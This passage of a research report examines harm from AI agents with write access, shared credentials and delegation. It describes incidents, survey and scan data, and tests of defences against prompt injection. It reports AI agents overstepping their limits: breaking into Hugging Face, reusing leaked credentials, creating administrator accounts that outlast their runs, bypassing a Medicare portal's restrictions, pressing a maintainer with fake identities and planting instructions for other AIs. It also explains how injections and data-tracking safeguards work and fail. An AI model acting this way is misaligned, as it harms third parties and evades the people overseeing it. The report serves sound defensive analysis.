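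From 8 August until at least 18 August, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from the Salesforce systems of Drift's customers, according to an advisory from Google Threat Intelligence Group. The security company Wiz reported that the attackers also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes connected to Drift.

The attackers did not need to trick a language model, because they could use the tokens to access Salesforce directly. An ordinary program that held the same tokens would have exposed the same data. The case is therefore evidence of the danger of giving credentials to an agent's supplier, but offers little evidence about how agents behave.

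Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected. Each had decided separately to connect Drift, but a single supplier held all their tokens. The thieves also took refresh tokens, which let a program obtain a new access token when the old one expires. Short-lived access tokens give little protection if an attacker can renew them.

The Drift theft is the clearest case of harm from reading alone. Exporting records requires only permission to read them, so a company that had limited Drift to read-only access could have lost the same data. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the tokens, which stopped further theft but could not recover the data already copied. Some affected companies believed the thieves wanted customers' contact details and support records for later attacks. Wiz advised customers to replace the credentials for every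 other service they had connected to Drift, so recovery extended well beyond Salesforce.

### The agents that entered Hugging Face

The most detailed account of an incident comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit security flaws, and they looked for the answers on Hugging Face instead of solving the tasks. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, though agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

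OpenAI gave agents in its research environment access to an internal server so that they could download software without using the public internet. Many of the agents shared a credential that also let them save files there. In May, an agent in a training run could not find a file that its task required, so it left a note on the server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. The shared credential allowed this, so the agents did not have to break in.

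OpenAI had early chances to stop this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the server unavailable. The next day, OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline and began removing the shared credential from new work. Testing resumed on 7 July.

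The agents soon got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. On 10 July, one found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online and posted them to a new message board, where other agents could use them. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also changed a private repository, but the change never reached any released software.

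Some of the effects outlasted the agents that caused them. When OpenAI responded on 20 July, it removed 22 administrator accounts its models had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. A day earlier, agents in a separate test had found material left behind by previous agents and used it to regain administrator access.

The two companies took several days to work out who was responsible. Willison recounts that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it recognised that an agent was behind it but did not know which model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after noticing the theft, and the match helped connect the two investigations. The agents'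 use of other people's credentials probably made them harder to identify.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that cannot complete a task by permitted means has more reason to try other means. ToolPrivBench similarly found that agents turned to broader tools after an error message.

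A download-only credential would probably have prevented the first message board. It might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents later found flaws in the server itself. But without any way to write anything, they could not have shared stolen credentials, created accounts or changed Hugging Face's code.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, another internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, a task that required only reading. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian government body, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public healthcare system. The agent bypassed the portal's restrictions and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

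OpenAI described the breach in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records, deleted data or kept a way to return.

The agent did not use an account or password, so stricter rules about credentials would not have prevented the incident. Removing its file-editing tools might not have helped either, if it could still send any request to the portal. Most of the harm was to confidentiality, and an agent its developers considered read-only could have caused it. A web tool that opened only approved pages would have been a stronger safeguard, though it would also have limited the research somewhat.

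OpenAI also took nearly 12 weeks to report the breach to Services Australia. The breach happened on 19 June, and OpenAI had documented it internally by 12 August, after reviewing records of past runs. The company emailed the agency on 10 September, and staff saw the message the next day. The test file apparently did no damage in the meantime. If the agent had changed a published statistic instead, researchers and journalists might have relied on the wrong figure for months.

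In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Australians the model was for internal use and did not have the same safeguards as its public products.

### Unsanctioned actions during a government test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience while testing agents on cybersecurity challenges in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

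In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files to real people, and tried to plant instructions where other AI systems might read and obey them. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases it credits this to human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

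AISI had given the agents open internet access to download the tools they needed, so they did not escape from a sandbox. It had also arranged for the developers' filters against dangerous hacking to be off. As with OpenAI's software server, the agents used access granted for downloading to write as well. An agent that could only fetch files from an approved list could not have opened accounts or submitted code.

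The agents in this case had created their own accounts. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them, so the accounts became shared credentials that nobody had issued.

Security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI and GitHub, the site that hosted the project, then removed what the agents had left there.

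### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out attackers and delegation because the answers are nearly the same for all six incidents. Only Drift involved an attacker, and none has a documented chain of delegation.

| Case | What the agent changed | Credential | Damage | Recovery | Could a read-only agent have caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | A production database | Access that covered live data | Deleted data | The user restored it by hand | No, but it could have given the same bad advice about recovery |
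| Gym booking | Bookings and a waiting list | Not reported | Another customer lost their place | The agent could not reverse it | No |
| Salesloft Drift | No changes reported | Customers' tokens, which attackers stole from the supplier | Theft of customer data | Companies cancelled the tokens but could not retrieve the data | Yes |
| Hugging Face | Files, accounts and code at two companies | One shared by many agents, then other people's | Theft of private data and code, and a server outage | The companies replaced credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt systems | Only the theft, if it already had the credentials |
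| Medicare portal | One test file | None | Exposure of non-public data and internal files | Nobody can undo the exposure | Most of it |
| AISI's test | Online accounts, messages and proposed code | Accounts the agents created | None found | AISI and GitHub removed what remained on the site | No |

The Hugging Face intrusion comes closest to an incident caused by delegation, but the agents were peers. OpenAI's models can start sub-agents and give them parts of a task through an official tool. Here, agents with independent tasks left notes for one another outside that tool. None was acting on authority delegated by another, so the narrowing rule would not have restricted them.

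Delegation may still have contributed indirectly. OpenAI believes its models learned to look for other agents because cooperation had been useful when they trained with the official tool. This is the company's interpretation of its own training records, and it doesn't show that a handover caused the break-in. The best evidence of harm passing from an orchestrator to a sub-agent still comes from experiments and from demonstrations on products such as ServiceNow's.

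The evidence that write access adds risk is stronger. A read-only agent could not have made the changes that directly caused the deletion at Replit and the lost place at the gym. However, the Drift incident had the most potential victims, and the attackers there only had to read data. Whether an agent can write is therefore a poor guide to the size of a loss when its credentials give access to the records of hundreds of companies.

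### The limits of incident reports

These cases cannot show how often agents cause harm, because the total number of comparable runs is not public for most of them. Nobody has published how many similar Replit sessions ended without a deletion, or how many gym bookings an assistant made correctly. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs, but a large total can also mislead, because even a very low breach rate can then produce many breaches. To use invented figures, if one run in 100 million leads to a breach, a company that carries out 2 billion runs should expect about 20 breaches.

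AISI does give a denominator. Its agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but this average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

Even these shares do not generalize to other settings. The runs were not independent, since some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left, and most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort. Some instructions also wrongly led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

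The tests at AISI and OpenAI also ran without safeguards that customers' agents would normally have. When OpenAI repeated its test with the software and instructions from its public products, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. The result is preliminary and comes from the company responsible for the incident, but it is a good reason not to assume that an office assistant would behave like a test agent.

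Disclosure is also selective. The Replit case became public because an angry customer posted about it. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, which had overlooked it for weeks. A company that never reviews its agents' old records will have fewer incidents to report than one that does, without being any safer. Public cases probably also overrepresent dramatic failures, because a small error, such as a wrong due date in a ledger, is unlikely to make the news.

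Outside investigators can correct some of this, within limits. The evaluation group METR (2026) sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the Hugging Face intrusion. They concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact their report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report marks an omission. In iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation claimed that OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after Hugging Face had contained it. By OpenAI's own dates, it made the connection a week after the activity at Hugging Face ended, which supports their claim.

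Early accounts of an incident may conflict on basic facts, such as whether the agent wrote data. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the agent had written files to an internal Medicare server. *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (Novaknown, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published account did not confirm this. But OpenAI had already acknowledged the test file in an email to Services Australia, which became public later. In September, a reader relying only on the published account might have concluded that the agent had only read data.

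Incident databases can preserve such errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry partly written by AI, records "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered his data. A researcher using that entry to compare how well people recover from agents' mistakes would count a successful recovery as a failure.

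## How common write access, shared credentials and delegation are

The overall harm to expect from AI agents depends partly on how many of them have write access, share credentials or delegate work. There is no central register of agents, so researchers estimate these numbers from published tools, samples of agents' calls, scans of servers and surveys of companies.

### What the available tools can do

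In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) used a language model to sort 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Human reviewers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

To estimate usage, Stein used monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, two sites that distribute software packages. They had figures for 3,854 of the servers. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of action tools in these downloads rose from 27% to 65%. (A summary of the study, the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, gives the starting share as 24%.) Over the whole period, action tools made up a much larger share of downloads than of published tools:

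| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | 36.0% | 64.8% |

A few popular servers account for this difference. On NPM, the top 13 received 79% of all downloads. Much of the growth came from tools that operate a web browser or a whole computer, so misclassifying one or two of these could noticeably change the result.

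Download counts also don't measure how often agents call a server. An agent might call a server thousands of times after one download, or never. Automated systems can inflate the count, as with Anthropic's PostgreSQL server, and servers that run remotely need no download.

Stein also had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. Installing a supplier database server with four tools that read and six that write therefore adds four perception uses and six action uses, even if the agent only looks up phone numbers. Similarly, a browser tool that clicks links counts as an action tool even if the agent uses it only to find a train time.

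The 65% is therefore a better guide to what agents could do than to what they did. Stein also warns that the downloads may mostly reflect tools that developers were trying out rather than using routinely.

The study would also miss a server's change from read-only to write access, because Stein recorded each server's tools only once, on 1 October 2025 for older servers and 1 February 2026 for newer ones. If a developer added a write tool in the summer of 2025, the study counts it as present from the start. The rise from 27% to 65% therefore reflects a change in which servers people downloaded.

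Stein found 47 servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, about 34 times as many. Payment servers grew at about the same rate as tools overall, which increased 36-fold in the same period.

Cohere's *Automation's Early Footprint* (2026) reports a later count of 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers in May 2026. This is nearly four times Stein's total, but much of the difference may come from the method. Cohere searched seven directories, while Stein used GitHub and one registry and left out servers that no GitHub user had starred. Both counts omit private servers, which companies build for their own systems and where an agent like the invoice assistant would probably find its payment tools.

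### What agents do with them

Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, reports that agents make more than five million calls to its MCP server every working day. Nearly a third of these, or about 1.6 million a day, are writes, such as creating a task or changing its status. The figures come from a promotional post, which does not separate minor writes, such as comments, from deletions. Writes may also be less common in other software, because people use task trackers largely to record things.

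Atlassian's third and Stein's 65% are compatible, because the share of calls that write data will usually be lower than the share of agents that can. To pay one invoice, version 2 of the invoice assistant might search the inbox, open an email, open its attachment, look up the supplier, check for an earlier payment and then schedule the new payment. Only the last of these six calls writes data, but the assistant could have made a payment at any point.

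Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a wider range of agents, using a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. Claude classified each call from its context. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. The 73% figure is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

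A rate of 0.8% per call can mean a much higher rate per task. If a task takes 50 calls and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action is:

1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 33%

The true share of tasks is probably lower, since irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain agents, such as those that write to customers. Anthropic cannot calculate this share because it cannot reliably tell which of its customers' calls belong to the same session.

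Irreversibility is also a poor measure of write access, because most file edits are reversible writes. Claude also scored the risk of groups of similar calls from 1 to 10, and some read-only groups scored higher than some that made changes. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Anthropic treats these scores as rough comparisons, and some of the calls may have come from tests.

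Human approval becomes less common as people get used to an agent. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but new users turn on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rises to more than 40%. However, experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting can limit the damage from a long series of edits, but it can't reverse a payment that has already gone through.

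### How servers check who is calling

Scans of live servers avoid relying on what people remember or choose to report. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 servers that agents could reach over the internet:

| What the server requires | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.6% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.0% |
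| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.5% |

About 70% of these servers did not use OAuth. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reported a higher share, 380 of 414 servers (92%). The two teams examined different sets of servers, so the higher figure does not mean that security got worse. Both figures include servers that require a static key, although the second team found that some of these keys were empty or easy to guess.

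*Exposed by Design* also reports that a larger group of 640 servers offered 687 tools that required no authentication and appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run system commands. An attacker who can reach such a tool can send it commands directly, without hijacking an agent. One server can offer several of these tools, so the number of exposed servers may be much smaller than 687.

Whether an MCP server requires a login may depend more on where it is hosted than on how careful its developer is. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), none of the servers hosted by the company Smithery were open to everyone, because Smithery puts its own OAuth login in front of all of them. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% were open, but this appears to be only seven of about 20 servers, so the share is very uncertain.

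None of these scans measures how many agents share a credential, because a server receives the same key whether one agent uses it or 44 people and agents do. Static keys are common in single-user set-ups, where nobody shares them. OAuth does not rule out sharing, since several agents may act through one employee's login. A server that requires no login may be harmless if it only provides public information, such as weather forecasts.

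Most data from inside companies comes from security suppliers. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) covers more than 1,200 organisations that Orca Security monitored in the second quarter of 2026. Among those that had adopted AI, 56% ran agent frameworks in production and 29.5% kept at least one AI credential in an insecure place. These credentials are mainly keys to AI services, and stealing one would not necessarily give access to the company's own databases. Orca sells cloud security, and its customers may not be typical.

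### What companies report about credentials

Surveys include direct questions about credential sharing, but the results depend heavily on the wording. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, ran the survey. Aembit, which sells systems for controlling agents' access, paid for it and helped write the questions.

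The best-known result is that 43% of organisations use shared or generic service accounts for agents. A second question in the same survey had a much lower figure:

| Question | Shared or generic account | A person's identity or permissions | The agent's own identity or permissions | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How is an agent's identity typically represented when it acts? | 43% | 31% | 36% | 12% |
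| How is an agent's access typically determined? | 11% | 23% | 18% | 16% |

The survey shows that many companies have some agents on shared accounts, but not that 43% of agents use them. Respondents could choose more than one answer to the first question, because the answers add up to 174%, including 52% for an application or workload identity. A company with 50 agents would count towards the 43% even if it used a shared account for only a few of them. The answers to the second question add up to about 100%, which suggests that respondents chose the main method. Even if the respondents were a random sample, chance could move the 43% by about six points in either direction.

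The summary of Baron's report also makes one result sound worse than it is. It states that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" between the actions of people and agents, but that figure includes everyone except the 32% who could do so "very clearly". In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to their context or to whoever initiated them.

Credential sharing seems rare in a different survey, where only 3% of 202 IT and security leaders acknowledged that their agents share or inherit credentials from people or service accounts. The research firm EMA ran the survey for Cequence, a company that sells protection for software interfaces, and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports the results.

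However, this was one of several answers to a question about policy. Another 32.2% required each agent to have its own identity but did not enforce the rule consistently, and some of their agents probably share credentials too. Only 54.5% had the rule and enforced it. The share of organisations where some agents share credentials could therefore be from 3% to about 45%, which is compatible with Baron's 43%.

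Although 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% limited agents' access to their task. Nearly 11% gave each agent all the permissions of the person who deployed it, which is the milder form of sharing.

Survey results can also change when others repeat them. In another survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 44% of respondents said they "use or plan to use" static API keys for agents. Strata, the software company that sponsored the survey, reports that 44% "use" them. Strata's wording implies that all of these respondents already have agents, though some may only be planning their first.

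Companies may not know how many agents they have. In the EMA survey, 47% could not reliably list all of them. A Cloud Security Alliance survey for Token Security, which sells identity controls for agents, found that 82% of companies had agents they had not known about. Only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, so some old agents probably still have working credentials. Security managers' answers about how their companies' agents log in can cover only the agents they know about.

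### Delegation

Evidence about delegation is much weaker. The one widely repeated figure comes from a survey for Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents. According to Claw Times, which cites the news site VentureBeat, 25.5% of deployed agents can create other agents and give them tasks. The same article also says that a quarter of enterprises have such agents, which is a different claim.

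The 25.5% figure would mean very different things as a share of agents and as a share of companies. Suppose 100 companies have 20 agents each. If 25.5% of all agents can create others, that is 510 agents. If 25 companies have just one such agent each, that is 25 agents, or about 1% of the total. The survey questioned 750 executives and 919 technical staff, according to Shadow AI Watch. None of them could have counted agents across the whole market, so the figure is at best an average of their estimates for their own companies.

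Shadow AI Watch reports that 45.6% of teams in the survey use shared API keys when agents authenticate to one another. Claw Times omits that the authentication is between agents and describes the keys as a method of "agent authentication" in general. Shadow AI Watch's description is more relevant to version 4 of the invoice assistant, where the payment agent could not tell which of several agents with the same key had sent a request.

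Public tools provide some indirect evidence of how common delegation is. Cohere found that a substantial share of the 696,291 tools in its dataset exist to help agents operate, including tools for registering agents and finding other agents. Developers are therefore building for delegation, but Cohere measured only what they had published, not how often it was used. Nearly 40% of organisations in the EMA survey had more than 20 active agents, but this doesn't establish how many delegate, since the agents may all work separately.

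### What commenters told the US government

On 8 January 2026, the US government published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which asked for public comment on threats and safeguards. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-5) summarises the replies. Commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that security worries are slowing adoption, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

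This agreement is evidence of what interested organisations think, but it cannot show how common any practice is. Commenters chose whether to respond, and people with a strong concern or a product to sell have more reason to write. Companies that adopted agents without thinking about security are unlikely to have replied. A comment may also represent one person or hundreds of companies. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, for example, describes a submission by two coalitions on behalf of companies that use agents.

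The EMA survey gives some evidence that security concerns slow adoption. A security or governance review had delayed or stopped a deployment at 67.8% of the organisations. But only 2.5% had paused deployment because of such concerns, so most were still going ahead.

### How readers become writers

An agent may gain write access without anyone deciding to make it a different kind of agent. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the job seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds. The team grants more access than the new task requires instead of designing a new role, and rarely reviews that access afterwards.

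Suppose version 1 of the invoice assistant finds that a supplier's address is out of date, and the employee asks whether it could correct the record. An administrator could let it edit only that field, but it is faster to give it write access to the whole supplier database, which would make it version 2. A month later, someone asks it to schedule payments as well. If setting up a separate token would take a week, the administrator might let it use the finance account instead, which would make it version 3. Each change saves time, and nobody compares the final permissions with those the company first approved.

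Access to several systems can build up in a similar way. Microsoft describes an agent connected to email, files, support tickets and a code repository. In its example, each connection may look low-risk, but nobody approved the combination. Teams often don't decide whether the agent acts under its own identity, a user's or a mixture of both, which makes the logs harder to interpret after an incident.

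Microsoft presents this drift as a pattern but gives no figures for how often it happens. The EMA survey shows that the conditions for it are common. In that survey, 38.1% of organisations gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it only periodically, and another 7.9% rarely or never reviewed it. Measuring the drift would require comparing each agent's original permissions with its current ones. A company with good access records could do this for its own agents, but no published study has done so across many companies.

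### What nobody has counted

Write access is common. Agents make over a million changes a day through Atlassian's server alone, and the most popular public tools can act as well as read. Many companies use shared accounts for at least some of their agents. But no reliable public figures exist for the share of working agents that can write, the number of agents that use each credential, or how often one agent hands work to another.

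No one has measured how often these permissions occur together, which matters because the risks add to one another. Suppose 60% of a company's agents can write data and 40% use shared credentials. The share that do both could be anything from zero to 40%, so anywhere from none to all of the agents with shared credentials could change records.

Some companies already have the information needed for better counts. A company that issues OAuth tokens knows the scope of each one, so it could publish the share of agents' tokens that permit writing. Anthropic can follow whole Claude Code sessions, so it could count how often the agent starts sub-agents and how many handoffs the work goes through. Shared keys would be harder to count, because a company that accepts a key cannot tell how many agents have a copy.

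## Tests of ways to limit what agents can do

Experiments can measure how much harm depends on a permission by removing it and recording what changes, which counts of agents cannot do. In NetInjectBench, blocking one write tool prevented most of the unsafe actions but also stopped every legitimate change. A test of a safeguard therefore also has to measure how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete.

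Most of the tests below use the AgentDojo benchmark, whose original version (*AgentDojo*, 2024) has 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. The completion rates below come from runs without an attack because some of the benchmark's attacks make a task impossible. For example, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a user who asks an agent to pay a bill that the planted text has replaced.

### Taking away write tools

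A simple safeguard is to have a model decide at the start which tools a task needs and remove the rest. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports that this cut successful injections from 152 to 20 in a test with GPT-4o. It cannot help when the attacker wants to use a tool that the task needs, such as the payment tool of an assistant that has to pay an invoice.

*CapLite* (2026) keeps the write tools but fixes every write before the agent reads any outside material. A planning model lists the writes the user's request calls for, and ordinary software blocks any addition to the list or change in its order. The agent can then make up to ten read-only calls and adapt them to what it finds. A stranger's email can still change what the agent looks up and tells the user, but it cannot add a payment or change the recipient, account or amount to a value the user did not state.

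This would suit an employee who asks the invoice assistant to pay £500 to a named account, but not one who asks it to pay this week's invoices, because the amounts and account numbers are in the invoices. CapLite also classifies tools as reading or writing based on verbs such as "get" and "send" in their names and descriptions. It refuses any tool it cannot classify, but a misleading description could defeat it, much as attackers got around the read-only modes of some products.

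A low attack success rate is weak evidence that a safeguard works if the agent would have resisted the attacks without it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that no attack on a small model succeeded in AgentDojo's office tasks, even with no defence, so any safeguard would have scored perfectly on them. In one run, the user asked about appointments, and a calendar entry contained instructions to forward a security code and delete the email containing it. The agent ignored the instructions and listed the appointments.

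### Asking a person before each write

Requiring human approval lets an agent keep its write tools and gives a person the chance to refuse each use. How well this works depends on how carefully the person reads each request.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that gaps in user review contributed to the damage in 105 (36%). In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, including a few of those 80, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. For example, a request to run a set-up script may look routine, but the script can contain any code. These reports cannot show how often approval works, since people have little reason to report a bad command they refused.

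Users turn on automatic approval because the alternative can be hundreds of requests in a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that asks for approval five times with one that asks 300 times. At 30 seconds per request, careful review would take two and a half minutes for the first and two and a half hours for the second. The paper argues that a harmful action is more likely to be approved in the longer list, because the reviewer gets tired and used to clicking "approve". This is a thought experiment, but according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), older studies have found that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and monitor automation less closely when they are busy.

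There is less direct evidence about people who supervise agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* notes that researchers have mostly studied code review and permission requests separately. Little is known about whether developers who check an agent's code carefully are equally careful about the actions it asks to take.

An attacker can also exploit the user's fatigue. The threat model in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) includes a hijacked model that floods the user with approval requests. Having another model review the requests would save time, but that model could miss some attacks. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated permission systems missed some unauthorized actions when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

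Approval requests that describe the effect of a write should help reviewers. An employee who supervises version 2 of the invoice assistant can judge "Pay £15,000 to Acme Ltd, whose bank details changed yesterday" more easily than a database command.

### Rules that follow the data

Some safeguards record where each piece of data came from and use that record to decide which actions to allow. This is the same idea as in Biba's integrity rules. Ordinary software makes the decision, so planted text cannot override the rules.

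*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* presents one such system, FIDES. If the invoice assistant used it, the process would go like this:

1. The assistant searches the inbox, and the software labels the text of each email as untrusted.
2. The software stores this text under a variable name. The planning model sees only the name, so it cannot obey anything in the email.
3. If the task requires information from the email, a separate model without tools extracts it and stores it under another name, with the same label.
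4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels. It might allow a message whose text came from an email, but only if trusted data determined the recipient and the decision to send it.

With these rules, none of the 152 injections that had worked on an ordinary GPT-4o agent succeeded, but the average share of tasks completed fell from 84% to 50%. An ordinary agent given the rules without the hidden variables completed only 42%. Many of the losses were deliberate. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. Other losses came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling variables, and switching to the stronger model o1 raised completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

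CaMeL, the method that fixes an agent's plan in advance, can also apply rules about which data each tool may accept. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested it with and without these rules on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without the rules, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded, compared with none of 588 with them, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from about 69% to 37.5% when the rules were on.

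*SPA* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another system that plans first. Adding data rules cut successful attacks from four in 949 to zero, but also cut task completion from 53% to 29%. The rules ended about half of all trials by rejecting the plan, usually because it passed untrusted data to a more trusted tool.

In both systems, few attacks succeeded even without the data rules. Garby and colleagues explain that a fixed plan is effective because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack in the banking tests, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, if the user asks for a summary of recent transactions, the plan contains no payment for the attacker to redirect. This is further evidence that write access matters. However, neither comparison included an unprotected agent, so neither measures how many attacks the fixed plan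 itself prevented.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system that uses mandatory access control, in which agents cannot change the rules that apply to them. SEAgent labels every agent, tool and database, then tracks how information moves between them. One rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to any tool above low sensitivity, even if the path runs through other agents. In a demonstration, a compromised web-browsing agent asked a smart-lock agent to open a door. SEAgent traced the request to its source and blocked it.

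SEAgent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39% to zero. On a different benchmark, API-Bank, Ji and colleagues found that it lowered the share of correct tool calls from 73% to 68%. That drop may understate the loss on AgentDojo, because API-Bank's tasks probably triggered SEAgent's rules less often. A rule that blocks payments after an agent reads untrusted text, for example, would also block AgentDojo's task of paying a bill from a file.

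| Safeguard | Successful attacks without it | With it | Tasks completed without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, with rules (GPT-4o) | 152 | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| CaMeL's data rules (GPT-5.2) | 1 of 240 | 0 of 231 | 67% | 38% |
| CaMeL's data rules (MiMo-v2.5) | 4 of 382 | 0 of 357 | 71% | 38% |
| SPA's data rules | 4 of 949 | 0 of 949 | 53% | 29% |
| SEAgent | 39% | 0% | 73% (API-Bank) | 68% (API-Bank) |

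SEAgent also depends on correct labels, which a language model assigned and people corrected. In one test, the system wrongly blocked two harmless tasks because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these false alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so attackers could then use it to influence the agent.

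Software that tracks data can also miss leaks. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program changes it under a secret condition. An attacker could exploit this with a program that leaves a variable unchanged when an account balance is high, then sends an email if the variable has not changed. The email would reveal that the balance is high, which the rules are supposed to keep secret. They built their own system, with a computer-checked proof that it does not have this kind of flaw.

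Better design can reduce the loss of useful work. *APPA* (2026) helps an agent find a permitted way to continue after the rules block an action. Under one set of test conditions, its agents completed 69–77% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 36–45% for a version of FIDES. This comparison applies only to the FIDES settings the researchers chose.

Defences can also make agents more expensive to run. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), agents that operate a computer screen used about 1.9 times as many tokens with a CaMeL-style defence as without one. With a FIDES-style defence, they used almost 30 times as many, because it sent the planning model the whole history at every step.

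### Credentials for a delegation chain

In version 4, the payment system has to decide whether to accept a request from the payment agent, which never dealt with the employee directly. Several existing standards can be combined to give it the information it needs:

1. The employee approves the work, and the company's authorization server gives the invoice assistant a token. It permits one payment of up to £5,000 to each of 12 suppliers.
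2. To pay Acme Ltd £500, the assistant sends this token to the server and asks for a new one that permits only that payment.
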